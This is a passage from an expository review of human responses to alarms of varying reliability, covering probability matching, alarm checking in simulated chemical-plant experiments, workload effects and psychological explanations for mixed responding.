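| Match without evidence | 25% | 25% | 25% | 37.5 |
| Weak evidence, best cut-off | 27% | 5% | 11% | 22.3 |
| Weak evidence, sluggish cut-off | 48% | 15% | 23% | 24.0 |
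| Stronger evidence, best cut-off | 67% | 6% | 21% | 12.7 |
| Perfect evidence | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0 |

Four of the six ways of responding give an overall response rate between 21% and 25%, but their errors range from 0 to 37.5. Two of those four do much better than ignoring every alarm, one does slightly better, and blind matching does worse.

A proper test of matching therefore has to measure each person's response rates to true and false alarms separately. A person with useful evidence answers true alarms more often than false ones, while someone who matches without evidence answers both equally often. Even 20 alarms at a precision of 0.5 can show this difference. A person with a d' of 2 should answer about eight of the ten true alarms and two of the ten false ones, while someone matching without evidence should answer about five of each.

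The first chemical-plant experiment is useful despite its small groups because its students saw only a red or green light, in a random order, and had nothing else to go on. Good judgement about individual containers therefore cannot explain why 21 students mixed their responses. They were lapsing, guessing or following a rule that did not help.

Experiments in which the alarms carry other cues lack this advantage. If true alarms tend to last longer, sound more urgent or come at a busier moment, people may learn the connection whether or not the researcher intended it. A mixed response rate in such an experiment is hard to interpret until the researcher separates true alarms from false ones. Using a cue may also delay the response. At a precision of 0.25, the nurse who uses length as evidence must wait more than 14 seconds before answering any alarm, and the formula includes no penalty for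 that delay.

### When people have an aid and their own eyes

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested matching directly in people who had evidence of their own. In three experiments, 113 adults judged which colour had a very slight majority in images made of blue and orange dots. In half of the main trials, an automated aid gave its answer before the image appeared. Bartlett and McCarley told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it.

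Unlike an alarm, the aid gave an answer every time. But participants still had to decide how far to trust a signal of known reliability, and the researchers could check the accuracy of every decision.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven model strategies. In the matching model, a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it at random 93% of the time. In the coin-flip model, the person defers half the time. In the "best decides" model, the more accurate of the two makes every decision. In the most efficient model that uses the aid's yes-or-no answers, people shift their own cut-off by the ideal amount, so they need less evidence to answer orange after the aid indicates orange.

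The aid raised people's d' by 0.54 on average, but they were still less accurate than if they had simply copied it. At first sight, the matching model fit these results best. With all three experiments combined, it predicted a d' that was 0.11 too high. The coin-flip model was 0.27 too low, "best decides" was 0.29 too high, and the ideal cut-off model was 0.69 too high.

But people could get a similar score by a different method, so Bartlett and McCarley also measured how strongly people's answers leaned towards the aid's. They leaned towards the aid far less than the matching model predicted, which means they overrode it much more often than a matcher would. They could still reach a similar accuracy if they tended to override the aid when their own evidence was strong, because those overrides would reduce accuracy less than random ones.

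The researchers next let the rate of giving way differ from person to person and estimated it from the data. The estimates were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100%, when they should have clustered around 93% if people were matching. The model's most typical rate was 50%. That figure alone might have looked like support for coin-flipping because, like an average, it hides the differences between people.

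A model with sluggish cut-offs, in which people shifted their cut-offs towards the aid's answer but only about half as far as they should have, fitted the data about equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer this model because they find it unlikely that people would have no shared tendency in how often they give way. Their argument seems right and fits the many earlier findings of sluggishness, but it rests on plausibility, as these data do not favour either model.

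Douer and Meyer found similar evidence in two experiments. They gave people classification aids of varying quality and compared each person's contribution to the outcome with that of an ideal user. The two were strongly correlated, except among people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid, who relied on it too little. Such people would follow only some of the aid's advice and might look like matchers, but their mistake was to put too much weight on their own weak evidence.

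People can also make the opposite mistake. Meyer and Kuchar describe two studies of simulated production in which participants kept responding to a warning light even when it had no connection with the state of the system. If people give too much weight to useless warnings and too little to good ones, their responses will increase too gradually as warnings improve, and the average could easily look like matching.

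Response times may help distinguish these accounts. In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues applied a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up over time until it reaches one of two limits. They report that the model revealed effects that the usual analyses of alarm decisions would probably have missed.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest testing this more directly by varying how obvious the right answer is. A person with a sluggish cut-off should override the aid more often when the image is clear, whereas one who defers to it at random should override it equally often either way. The same test would work for alarms. Researchers could vary the strength of the evidence that an alarm is false and see whether people ignore more alarms when it is strong. A true matcher would ignore just as many when it is weak.

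## What changes when operators can check an alarm or are busier?

When people can check other data before deciding, nearly all of them stop ignoring alarms, even alarms that are false nine times in ten. When they also have more work to do, some start ignoring alarms again. Manzey and colleagues found both effects in three further experiments with their simulated chemical plant, in which 200 students could inspect a container before deciding what to do with it.

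### When a check is worth its time

An operator who can check an alarm can act at once, ignore it, or check it and act only if it is true. Manzey and colleagues, following Allendoerfer, Pai and Friedman-Berg (2008), divide the decision into two stages. The operator first judges from the precision alone whether the alarm is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and if so acts or ignores it straight away. Otherwise the operator looks at the data before deciding.

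The formula for the response threshold is easy to extend to this case. As before, p is the precision, C the loss from an unneeded response and M the loss from a missed event. Let K be the loss from the time that a check takes, and suppose that the check always gives the right answer. Ignoring an alarm then has an expected cost of pM, acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and checking costs K whether or not the alarm is true. Checking is the cheapest of the three when

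K / M < p < 1 − K / C

The operator should ignore every alarm if precision is below this range and act on every alarm at once if it is above. The range narrows as checks take longer. If K is more than CM / (C + M), checking isn't worthwhile at any precision.

Students gained or lost two points on each decision in the simulated plant, so C and M were both 4. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on the chemical orders, worth 1.5 points each. In the first experiment, where nobody could check, students with alarms of low or medium precision placed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, or about one every ten seconds. At that rate, a check should have lost them about three quarters of an order, or 1.15 points.

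| Precision | Expected loss from ignoring | Expected loss from acting at once | Loss from checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.15 | Ignore |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.15 | Check or ignore |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.15 | Check |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.15 | Check or act |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.15 | Act |

The table is symmetrical because the two errors carry the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues expected the students' behaviour to be symmetrical too, with the most checks at a precision of 0.5 and the fewest at 0.1 and 0.9.

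Real checks are usually less reliable than this one, which narrows the range further. If the check gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the operator would lose another 0.4 points per check on average, and checking would be worthwhile only at precisions between about 0.39 and 0.61. A check also delays the response to a real event, which did no harm in the simulated plant but could be disastrous in a cockpit.

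### Eighty students with an eight-second check

The second experiment had 16 students at each of the five levels of precision. To check a container, a student clicked a button, picked the container from a list and waited two seconds for a coloured image of the heat inside it. The image always correctly showed whether the container was faulty. If a student clicked nothing within five seconds, the container passed.

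Checking was the most common response at every precision from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.1 and 0.3, none of the 32 students ignored nearly every alarm, and only two ignored more than half. In the first experiment, 12 of 23 students had ignored nearly every alarm at these precisions. Students also ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first block, so they were not losing patience with the false ones.

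At a precision of 0.9, students mostly acted at once, but only five of the 16 did so for nearly every alarm in the second block. The other 11 acted at once on 23% to 82% of alarms and checked many of the rest.

The students with the least precise alarms made the best decisions. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a precision of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. At 0.9, acting on every alarm would have been right 90% of the time and checking was always right, so any mixture of the two should have scored at least 90%. The students must therefore have left some alarms unanswered, perhaps because they ran out of time. About 72 of every 100 containers set off an alarm at this precision, compared with 42 at 0.1.

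This checking took effort away from placing orders. At precisions of 0.5 and below, students placed an average of 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call the checking of very unreliable alarms "over-checking", because the students could have spent the time on other work.

Over-checking at a precision of 0.1 lost students a small number of points. A student who ignored every alarm would have judged about 90% of them correctly, compared with about 98% with checking. That difference is three or four more correct decisions per block, worth about 13 points, but 14 fewer orders meant 21 fewer points. The net loss was about the value of five orders. At a precision of 0.3, checking was clearly worthwhile. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than if students had ignored every alarm, which was worth about 47 points per block, well above the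 21 points lost on orders. These figures are rough because they compare different groups of students and assume that orders fell equally at each precision.

### A longer check and a third task

In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds. By the calculation above, checking should no longer have been worthwhile, because a check that long would lose two points, as many as guessing at a precision of 0.5 and more than the better guess at any other precision.

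The students still checked alarms, though slightly less than those in the second experiment. The decrease was similar at every precision, and checking remained the most common response at precisions from 0.1 to 0.7. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

They may have had a good reason to check often, because checks reduced orders by less than their length suggests. Students with the 14-second check placed about 59 orders in their only block, as many as students with the eight-second check placed in their first. Perhaps checking made the block last longer, or students did their sums faster between checks. Either would make frequent checking less wasteful than calculated.

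Being busier had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each exchange took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

| | Eight-second check | 14-second check | Third task added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Most common response at 0.1 | Check | Check | Ignore |
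| Most common response at 0.3 and 0.5 | Check | Check | Check |
| Most common response at 0.7 | Check | Check | Act at once |
| Most common response at 0.9 | Act at once | Act at once | Act at once |
| Orders in the first or only block | 58.8 | 59.0 | 49.7 |

At a precision of 0.1, three of the 12 students now ignored more than 90% of alarms, so the extreme cry-wolf effect returned even though everyone could still check. At 0.7, students mostly acted without checking. Manzey and colleagues describe this as somewhat more rational than what the less busy students did, which is correct according to the formula. Accuracy was again highest at a precision of 0.1.

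The extra task made students' time more valuable, since those who stopped to check now neglected two tasks instead of one, but this probably doesn't fully explain why they checked less. Students in the fourth experiment earned about 163 points per block from their other tasks (75 from orders and 88 from coolant), compared with about 88 in the third, so each second of their time was worth a little under twice as much. The longer check had taken a little under twice as many seconds as the shorter one. The two changes should therefore have discouraged checking about equally, but only the extra task discouraged it much.

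People may be more sensitive to work piling up than to the length of a check, or they may find it hard to break off in the middle of a sequence of valves. The comparison is loose because a coolant exchange partly runs by itself while the student does something else. If the comparison holds up, a manager who wants operators to check alarms would gain more by cutting their other tasks than by making the check a few seconds faster.

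### Why check an alarm that is almost certainly false?

Acting on an alarm at a precision of 0.9 carries a 10% risk of an unneeded response, and ignoring one at 0.1 carries a 10% risk of a miss. Students lost the same number of points for either error, but those with the eight-second check mostly accepted the risk of an unneeded response and almost always checked to avoid the risk of a miss. The difference was weaker in the third task, though busy students still checked significantly more alarms at 0.3 than at 0.7.

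Their responses to green lights, which meant the system had found no fault, were even more lopsided. Students with the eight-second check hardly ever checked green lights when 98% were correct, but they checked about 40% of them when 93% were correct and the other 7% missed a fault.

One explanation is that the students minded misses more than the official penalty of 4 points warranted. If a check loses them 1.15 points, checking at a precision of 0.1 is worthwhile for anyone who minds a miss as much as losing 11.5 points, about three times the penalty. If a check really loses them only about half a point, as the fall in orders suggests, the threshold drops to about 5 points, a quarter more than the penalty. Students who had just read that they were running a chemical plant could easily have minded misses that much.

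In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey (2013) tested whether the chemical plant setting explained the earlier result. They gave people a low-risk monitoring task and called the alarm an "assistant system". Its cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. The 10% group put a lot of effort into checking and the 90% group did not, almost exactly as in the earlier study. Günzler and Manzey conclude that people have a general bias towards doing what an automated aid suggests, and will tolerate some uncertainty when they follow it but not when they contradict it.

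Their experiment shows that a dangerous setting is not necessary, but is weaker evidence for a bias towards following aids, because someone who contradicts a cue by ignoring it also risks missing whatever the cue was about. A green light can separate the two explanations, because people follow it by doing nothing. If people were simply happy to follow the system, they would have trusted a green light that was correct 93% of the time at least as readily as a red one that was correct 90% of the time. But they checked a large share of the green lights, which suggests that they were trying to avoid misses.

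Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) provide a more direct comparison in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. They showed 72 students in Israel a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and asked them to decide whether it contained a 3. An aid indicated "target" or "no target", and the students could give up two points to look at the picture for another three seconds. A correct decision earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it cut the chance of error by more than ten percentage points.

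For one group, both kinds of cue were correct 80% of the time, yet the students took a second look more often after "no target". A bias towards following the aid would have affected both cues equally. Students showed the same pattern when Wiczorek and Meyer replaced the labels with "tissue A" and "tissue B" and presented the task as sorting cells instead of screening for cancer. They point out that this version was not quite neutral, because only one type of picture contained a 3, so students could still think of the 3 as something they might miss.

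The cancer story increased checking overall, and most of the increase came from students whose aid was prone to false alarms. So perceived danger affects checking, even though the asymmetry can appear without it.

Aversion to misses is therefore the better of the two explanations, but it may not hold everywhere. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked people how much they would pay for warnings of varying quality. When the bad event was unlikely, people gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms. This fits the over-checking in the simulated plant, where only 5% of containers were faulty when the alarm's precision was 0.1. When the bad event was likely, people gave too little weight to the cost of misses, an error they would not have made if they were always averse to misses. Buying a warning is different from responding to one, but the result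 suggests that how people weigh the two errors depends on how common the event is.

### What earlier experiments found about checking

The Berlin results agree closely with Bliss's 2003 review, which covered precisions from 0.50 to 0.75. Up to 52% of people responded all-or-none when they could not check, but according to Manzey and colleagues, only 0 to 12% did so when they could check whether an individual alarm was true. In the simulated plant, at precisions of 0.5 and 0.7, 11 of 23 students (48%) responded all-or-none when they could not check. With the 14-second check, two of 24 students acted at once on nearly every alarm and one ignored more than 80% of them, so 8% responded all-or-none, or 13% if the student who ignored most alarms is counted.

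The review shows that few people treat every alarm the same way when they can check, but it does not show that they match. The Berlin experiments recorded checks separately, and most of the students who were not all-or-none were checking. At a precision of 0.5, a student who checked every alarm would act on half of them, and a log of only the final actions would look like perfect matching. Mixed responding is therefore evidence for matching only when people cannot check, or when the researcher separates checked alarms from unchecked ones.

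The review also did not cover the low precisions at which the Berlin students behaved most surprisingly. Its data all came from precisions of 0.50 or above, where ignoring every alarm never beats acting on every alarm if both errors carry the same penalty. Bliss's data therefore could not have shown whether being able to check an alarm would keep people from ignoring alarms they should ignore.

*Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity* (Bliss, Jeans and Prioux, 1996) tested 100 students who responded to alarms during a continuous tracking task. Students who received information about the validity of each alarm responded less often, but more appropriately, than those who did not. In Berlin, by contrast, the option to check made students less likely to ignore alarms. The two results are compatible because good information reduces needless responses as well as misses.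 If someone has been answering 40% of alarms blindly when 25% of alarms are real, perfect information will cut their response rate to 25% while raising the share of real events they answer from 40% to 100%.

Bliss, Jeans and Prioux also found that students who knew the system's overall reliability beforehand responded more often than those who did not. Knowing the overall reliability therefore can't replace knowing whether a particular alarm is true, and the two can change response rates in opposite directions.

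Bliss and Dunn (2000) provided earlier evidence for the effect of workload in *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload*. They found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect when false alarms were common. Manzey and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for expecting a third task to make operators ignore alarms again.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005) measured the effect in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Their 30 students did tasks modelled on flying a plane while a second screen, at a right angle to the first, gave alarms about two engines. Only 18% of the alarms were true. To respond, students pressed a key to see the oil temperature and pressure, then either reset the system or cancelled, so the response rate measured how often they checked the alarms.

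Each student went through quiet and busy periods in the same session. An autopilot steered during the quiet periods, while during the busy ones students steered by hand and dealt with failing pumps. They checked 51% of alarms when it was quiet and 40% when it was busy. These rates combine an ordinary alarm with a version that marked its likelier alarms. Because the same people worked under both conditions, this is cleaner evidence about workload than the Berlin comparison of separate groups.

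With the ordinary alarm, students checked 54% of alarms on average. This was three times the rate that matching predicts, but well below the 100% that would maximize the expected alarm score. Checking a true alarm and then resetting the system earned three points in total, while checking a false one and cancelling earned nothing. Ignoring a true alarm lost three points, and ignoring a false one earned one. If p is the alarm's precision, the expected score is 3p for checking and 1 − 4p for ignoring, so checking is better whenever p is above 1/7, or about 0.14. At a precision of 0.18, checking all of 100 alarms would earn 54 points, ignoring them all would earn 28, and checking 54% of them would earn about 42.

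That calculation leaves out the harm that checking did to the flying tasks, which could have made it sensible to skip some alarms, especially in the busy periods. This harm may also explain why these students checked only about half of their alarms, while the less busy students in Berlin checked almost all of theirs, even though the Berlin alarms were less precise. The students varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so some must have checked most of their alarms and others relatively few.

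## Why would people match instead of choosing one policy?

In the first chemical-plant experiment, 21 of the 56 students mixed their responses, and 14 of them did so at precisions where mixing lost them points. Psychologists have several explanations for this, but most come from studies of games like guessing which light will come on, where players usually see after each guess whether they were right.

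In the scored blocks, the students in the plant saw only their overall results, at the end of each block. An explanation that depends on people reacting to the latest outcome could therefore hold for guessing games but not for these students.

### Looking for patterns in random sequences

People often see patterns in random sequences. A player who has seen green, green, red, green, green may suspect that every third light is red and guess accordingly. Any rule that fits the past outcomes must predict red about as often as it has appeared, so someone who tries one rule after another will guess red at about that rate.

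Matching can be clever. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found that some of the people who matched in a random sequence were more likely to find a pattern when there was one. Other matchers used a simpler rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a guess if it was right and switching if it was wrong. In one of the two experiments, the people who used this rule had low working memory capacity.

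Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, in *Maximizing as satisficing*, adapted this design to compare 81 people working alone with 27 groups of three. The participants predicted whether a square would appear above or below a cross. In half of the 576 trials, the order was random and the square had a 67% chance of appearing in the likelier position. In the other half, a sequence of 12 positions repeated 24 times. The groups did as well as the best individuals in the random half, but no better than the average individual in the half with a pattern. Recordings of their discussions linked missing the pattern to settling for the likelier position on every trial as good enough. An all-or-none policy is therefore not always a sign of careful thought. An operator who ignores every alarm may have worked out that this is best, or may have given up trying to tell which alarms are true.

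Szollosi and colleagues found that participants mostly gave estimates that changed with the time since the last bad outcome, and that they acted on these estimates. When they thought a bad outcome was more likely, 83% of participants chose the gamble less often. Yet participants later recalled seeing about 15 bad outcomes on average, when the true number was 18. Szollosi and colleagues conclude that people kept track of how often bad outcomes happened but wrongly believed that they could predict when.

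If operators search for patterns, their response to an alarm should depend on the alarms just before it. After four false alarms in a row, for example, an operator might feel that a true one was due and answer the fifth. Anyone with a log of alarms, responses and outcomes could check for this. In a real plant the search might succeed, because false alarms have causes. An operator who keeps looking might notice that a sensor trips whenever a certain door opens.

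Pattern search is common, but it may not reduce performance much. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults in a game where the better option paid off 70% of the time. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. Exploration, trying the other option to see what happens, reduced it by 19%, and giving too much weight to recent outcomes reduced it by 13%.

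The reasoning also has a gap, which Koehler and James have pointed out. A player looking for a pattern could guess green every time until they found one. That would earn more than matching and leave more attention for the search.

### A quick answer to an easier question

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, suggest that matching is a mistake caused by a quick intuition. Someone who knows that three quarters of the marbles in a bag are green easily expects 15 green marbles in the next 20 draws. Deciding how many times to guess green is harder, so people reuse that number and guess green 15 times. Koehler and James call this expectation matching.

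They tested it against pattern search by removing the sequence of draws for some participants. The 120 students either watched 40 draws from a bag or were told that 30 had been green and 10 red. They then bet on 20 more draws, earning $0.50 for each correct guess. Half guessed one draw at a time without seeing the results, and the other half only stated how many times they would guess each colour. Students who were told only the totals and gave only totals in return had no way to find or use a pattern.

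Removing the sequence made no significant difference. Across conditions, 46 students matched their own estimate of the odds exactly, and only 14 maximised by guessing the likelier colour every time. In a second study with hypothetical payments, 46 students matched exactly and 11 maximised. Of those 46 matchers, 24 came from the condition with no sequence, the opposite of what pattern search predicts.

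In the first study, 18 of the 46 matchers later ranked maximising above matching when a questionnaire described both, while only one of the 14 maximisers switched the other way. These 18 students had apparently not thought of maximising, or had not considered it for long enough. The other 28 still preferred matching or failed to see why it was worse, so a lack of reflection explains only part of the result. Koehler and James also cite findings by West and Stanovich from 2003 and 2008 that people with higher cognitive ability are more likely to maximise.

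Expectation matching applies easily to alarms. A student who learns that 30% of alarms are true expects three of the next ten to be true and responds to three. This requires only a rough idea of the alarms' precision, not feedback after each one, so it could have happened in the simulated plant.

This explanation can also be tested by changing how bad a miss is. If a miss became 20 times as bad, someone who copies the expected number of true alarms would respond at the same rate, because that number would not change. Someone weighing the consequences would answer far more alarms.

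Thinking about alarms in batches should also make operators more likely to match. *Banking on a Bad Bet* describes three experiments that made people less likely to form expectations about a whole run of events, or to see those expectations as relevant, and matching became less common. An operator who gets one alarm a month has little reason to think about the next ten, so they should be less prone to matching than one who gets ten an hour.

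### Is matching the easy option?

Searching for patterns takes effort, so if people match because they are searching, giving them a second task should reduce matching. Expectation matching takes less effort and happens when people do not stop to think, so under that account a second task should increase matching.

Wolford and colleagues reported in 2004 that a memory task made people maximise more, which supported pattern search. But Schulze, James and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than five times as many participants in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load* (2019) and found no statistically significant effect. This removes some of the best evidence for pattern search, but it gives little support to the other side because matching did not clearly increase either. The effect of workload on alarm responses therefore probably depends more on the value of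 the operator's time than on a general tendency of busy people to match less.

Saldana and colleagues dispute that matching is the default. They argue that it is the most demanding strategy in these games, because it results from a search for patterns, and that people drop it when the search gets harder. They made the search harder by adding a third option, and counted how many people had settled on the best option by the last 60 trials.

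| Game | Maximised with two options | Maximised with three options |
|---|---|---|
| 240 trials | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 480 trials | 13 of 39 | 26 of 39 |

In the longer game, 11 of the 39 people with two options were matching at the end, compared with two of the 39 with three options. Saldana and colleagues also tested 20 Guinea baboons, which earned wheat pellets for correct choices. All the baboons were maximising by the end, with either two or three options. They found this policy without instruction, so it would be odd if adults had to think hard to find it.

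These results are good evidence that people do not match in every task. They are weaker evidence against the idea of a quick intuition than they seem, because the participants saw the outcome of every choice for hundreds of trials and were instructed to think about one trial at a time. Koehler and James gave their students neither advantage. People could easily follow an intuition in their first choices and then abandon it as they gain experience.

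Experience and knowledge of the odds seem to work especially well together. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2019) reports an ordinary guessing game with 420 trials. In the last third of the game, people who had known the odds from the start chose the better option 94% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had to learn them. People who described their approach as strategic also maximised more, while believing in a pattern had no significant effect on choices.

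Operators responding to alarms often lack the conditions that helped these players. They choose between two options, acting on an alarm or ignoring it, and Saldana and colleagues found the least maximising in two-option choices. Operators may also never learn whether an alarm they ignored was true.

### Acting on a small sample

People can match without any idea of the odds. In a game of guessing which of two lights will come on, a player who follows win-stay, lose-shift always guesses the light that came on last. The guesses repeat the outcomes one trial late, so the player guesses each light as often as it comes on.

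A slightly larger sample moves people towards maximising. Feher da Silva and colleagues give the example of someone who always guesses the more common of the last three outcomes. If green has a 70% chance each time, this player will guess green with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. That is slightly more often than the 70% that matching predicts, and the player needs no preference for mixing guesses to produce it.

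The share of alarms an operator answers depends on how much evidence they want before acting. At a precision of 0.3, an operator who answers if at least two of the last three alarms were true will answer 22% of alarms. A more cautious operator might answer if at least one of the last two was true, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the precision. This rule gives response rates of 19%, 51%, 75% and 91% at precisions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

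Those figures are very close to the averages for the mixed groups in the simulated plant, which were 0.20, 0.47, 0.66 and 0.84. But the students cannot have been following the rule, because they did not know which of the last two alarms had been true. At most, they could have recalled a couple of examples from practice. Four averages are easy to fit, so a good fit is weak evidence of what people were doing.

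Relying on small samples could produce a cry-wolf effect instead of matching when people learn about an alarm only by answering it. An operator who answers only if the last alarm they investigated was true will stop answering after the first false one and never get a reason to start again.

People might also sample from their own beliefs. Someone who thinks an alarm has a 70% chance of being true might answer it with a probability of 0.7, as if drawing one ticket from a box in which 70% of the tickets are marked "true". This is called posterior probability matching because the probability is the person's estimate after considering the evidence about that particular alarm.

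Matching within each group of similar alarms is the same as ordinary matching if all the alarms look alike, but otherwise it is considerably better. In the earlier example of 100 alarms, 40 have a precision of 0.55 and 60 have a precision of 0.05. A person who matches within each group answers 22 of the 40 and 3 of the 60, so their overall response rate is 25%, the same as the overall precision. They make 25.5 errors on average, compared with 37.5 for someone who answers 25% of the alarms at random and 21 for someone who follows the best policy.

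Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested this idea by showing people the same images twice. Someone who answers at random with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 will repeat their answer only 58% of the time. Someone who always picks the likelier answer will be more consistent, because their answers will differ only when their perception varies between viewings.

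Three practised observers judged the order of black and white spots hidden in visual noise over thousands of trials. Their answers were more consistent than they would be under posterior matching, which means choosing each answer with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being correct. An experienced operator reading a noisy display is therefore unlikely to match in this way. Murray and colleagues also found some evidence of greater consistency in 22 beginners, but they leave open whether inexperienced people match. Repeating identical alarm displays would be a good way to test whether operators new to an alarm do.

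### Misjudging the precision

Operators might also mix at the wrong rate because they misjudge how often the alarm is true. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) measured this perception in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* After practice, 56 participants filled in a table of how often the system had been right and wrong, with and without an alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey then calculated the precision that each participant perceived.

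Participants overestimated a precision of 0.1 and underestimated precisions of 0.7 and 0.9. Their estimates at 0.3 and 0.5 did not differ significantly from the true values. Perceived precision correlated with the response rate at 0.65. Trust in the alarm, which was lowest at a precision of 0.5, did not explain this correlation.

This paper appears to report the same 56 participants as the first of the four experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014. The sample size, group sizes, payoffs, and the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates all match. The paper therefore adds a measurement to that experiment rather than independently replicating it.

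We would expect noisy estimates to err towards the middle. Someone judging a precision of 0.1 can guess too low by at most 0.1 but too high by as much as 0.9, so careless or uncertain answers pull the average up, and at 0.9 they pull it down. Szollosi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people overestimate rare events.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants with more precise alarms gave higher estimates and also answered more alarms, which alone would produce a correlation across the five groups. It would be stronger evidence if, among people with the same alarm, those who overestimated its precision answered more often.

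Misjudging the precision also does not explain why anyone matches, although it can change how often a matcher responds. A student who believes that the precision is 0.2 when it is 0.1 should still ignore every alarm if missing a real problem is as bad as responding to a false alarm. Misjudgement cannot have mattered much in this experiment anyway, because the students saw the true figures before the scored blocks.

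Misjudging an alarm's reliability could matter much more outside the laboratory. Most operators are not given a table of true and false alarms, and they may base their estimates on a few memorable cases.

### Not wanting to ignore every alarm

The last psychological explanation is that people find it hard to ignore an alarm completely. Ignoring 100 alarms in a row feels negligent, even when it is the best policy, so they compromise by answering a few. They may do this to ease their conscience, or to have something to say to a supervisor after an accident.

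An operator who minds misses more than the official penalty implies has a lower response threshold, but this alone does not lead them to respond to some alarms and ignore others. That mix becomes attractive only if each additional ignored alarm troubles them more than the last.

Suppose that this discomfort grows with the square of the share of alarms ignored. If r is the share answered, C the loss from an unneeded response, M the loss from a missed event and B the strength of the discomfort, the expected cost per alarm is

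r(1 − p)C + (1 − r)pM + B(1 − r)²

This is a curve with its lowest point where the share ignored is

1 − r = ((1 − p)C − pM) / (2B)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. If C and M are both 1 and B is 0.5, the operator should answer 20% of alarms at a precision of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and all of them at 0.5 or above. Reluctance can therefore produce mixed responding at rates above the precision when alarms are mostly false. At high precisions it gives no reason to ignore any alarms at all.

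None of the experiments described so far measured this discomfort. The only evidence for it is indirect and comes from students' aversion to misses when they could check alarms. When checking is impossible, that aversion could lead someone to answer a few alarms, but it could also lead them to answer every one.

### When mixing makes sense

The proof that an all-or-none policy is best assumes that nothing changes from one alarm to the next and that no one else's choices matter. If those assumptions fail, mixing responses can be the best policy.

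**The alarm's reliability may change.** *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* reports Gallistel's suggestion that matching is a built-in policy that helps in changing environments because it keeps people trying all the options. An operator who ignores every alarm will not notice if a technician repairs the sensor. But an operator who answers every alarm will also notice changes, so this argument supports mixing responses only when the alternative is to ignore every alarm.

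The need to detect changes in an alarm's reliability doesn't support matching in particular. Suppose an operator answers one alarm in 20 as a test. If a repair raises the alarm's precision from 0.1 to 0.9, the next two tests have an 81% chance of both finding a true alarm, compared with 1% before the repair. The operator will probably notice the change within about 40 alarms, while wasting very few responses.

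**Each response may take more from other work than the one before.** The first few responses in a shift might use up idle minutes, while later ones interrupt something important. Suppose an operator gets 100 alarms and loses 100 points for each real event ignored. The first response takes one point's worth of other work, the second takes two points' worth, and so on. At a precision of 0.25, a response saves 25 points on average, so the operator should answer 25 of the 100 alarms. At a precision of 0.5, the operator should answer 50.

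Exact matching is the best policy in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If ignoring a real event lost 150 points, the best response rates would be about 37% and 75%. An observer would see a person who responds in proportion to precision, but too often, and might mistake a sensible policy for a bias.

**Faults may stay until someone responds.** Ellerby and Tunney studied a similar situation with a foraging game in which uncollected food remained for later. One patch of woodland produced an item on 49% of trials and the other on 21%, and a player could take one item per trial. Visiting only the richer patch would leave the food that piled up in the other uncollected. A player who always picks the patch more likely to hold food at that moment goes to the richer one about two thirds of the time. By the end, the 60 players chose the richer patch on 66% of trials if they knew the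 rates and 63% if they did not. Ellerby and Tunney suggest that matching may be a habit from such environments that people carry over to games where it does not work.

Answering only some alarms can make sense if faults accumulate. Suppose that each alarm has a 0.1 chance of signalling a new fault, that faults remain until someone looks, and that looking is worthwhile once the chance of finding one is above 0.5. An operator who has ignored six alarms should answer the seventh, a response rate of 14%, because the chance that at least one of the seven was true is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52. If each alarm's chance is 0.3 instead, the same rule means answering every second alarm. This rough rule leaves out the harm done while a fault waits, and it works only if a late response still helps.

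**People may be competing.** *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (Alpern and Broom, 2026) describes a race in which matching is rational. Several searchers start at a junction, and one of the roads leads to a treasure. They all have the same satnav, which points to the right road with a known probability, and those who arrive first share the treasure equally.

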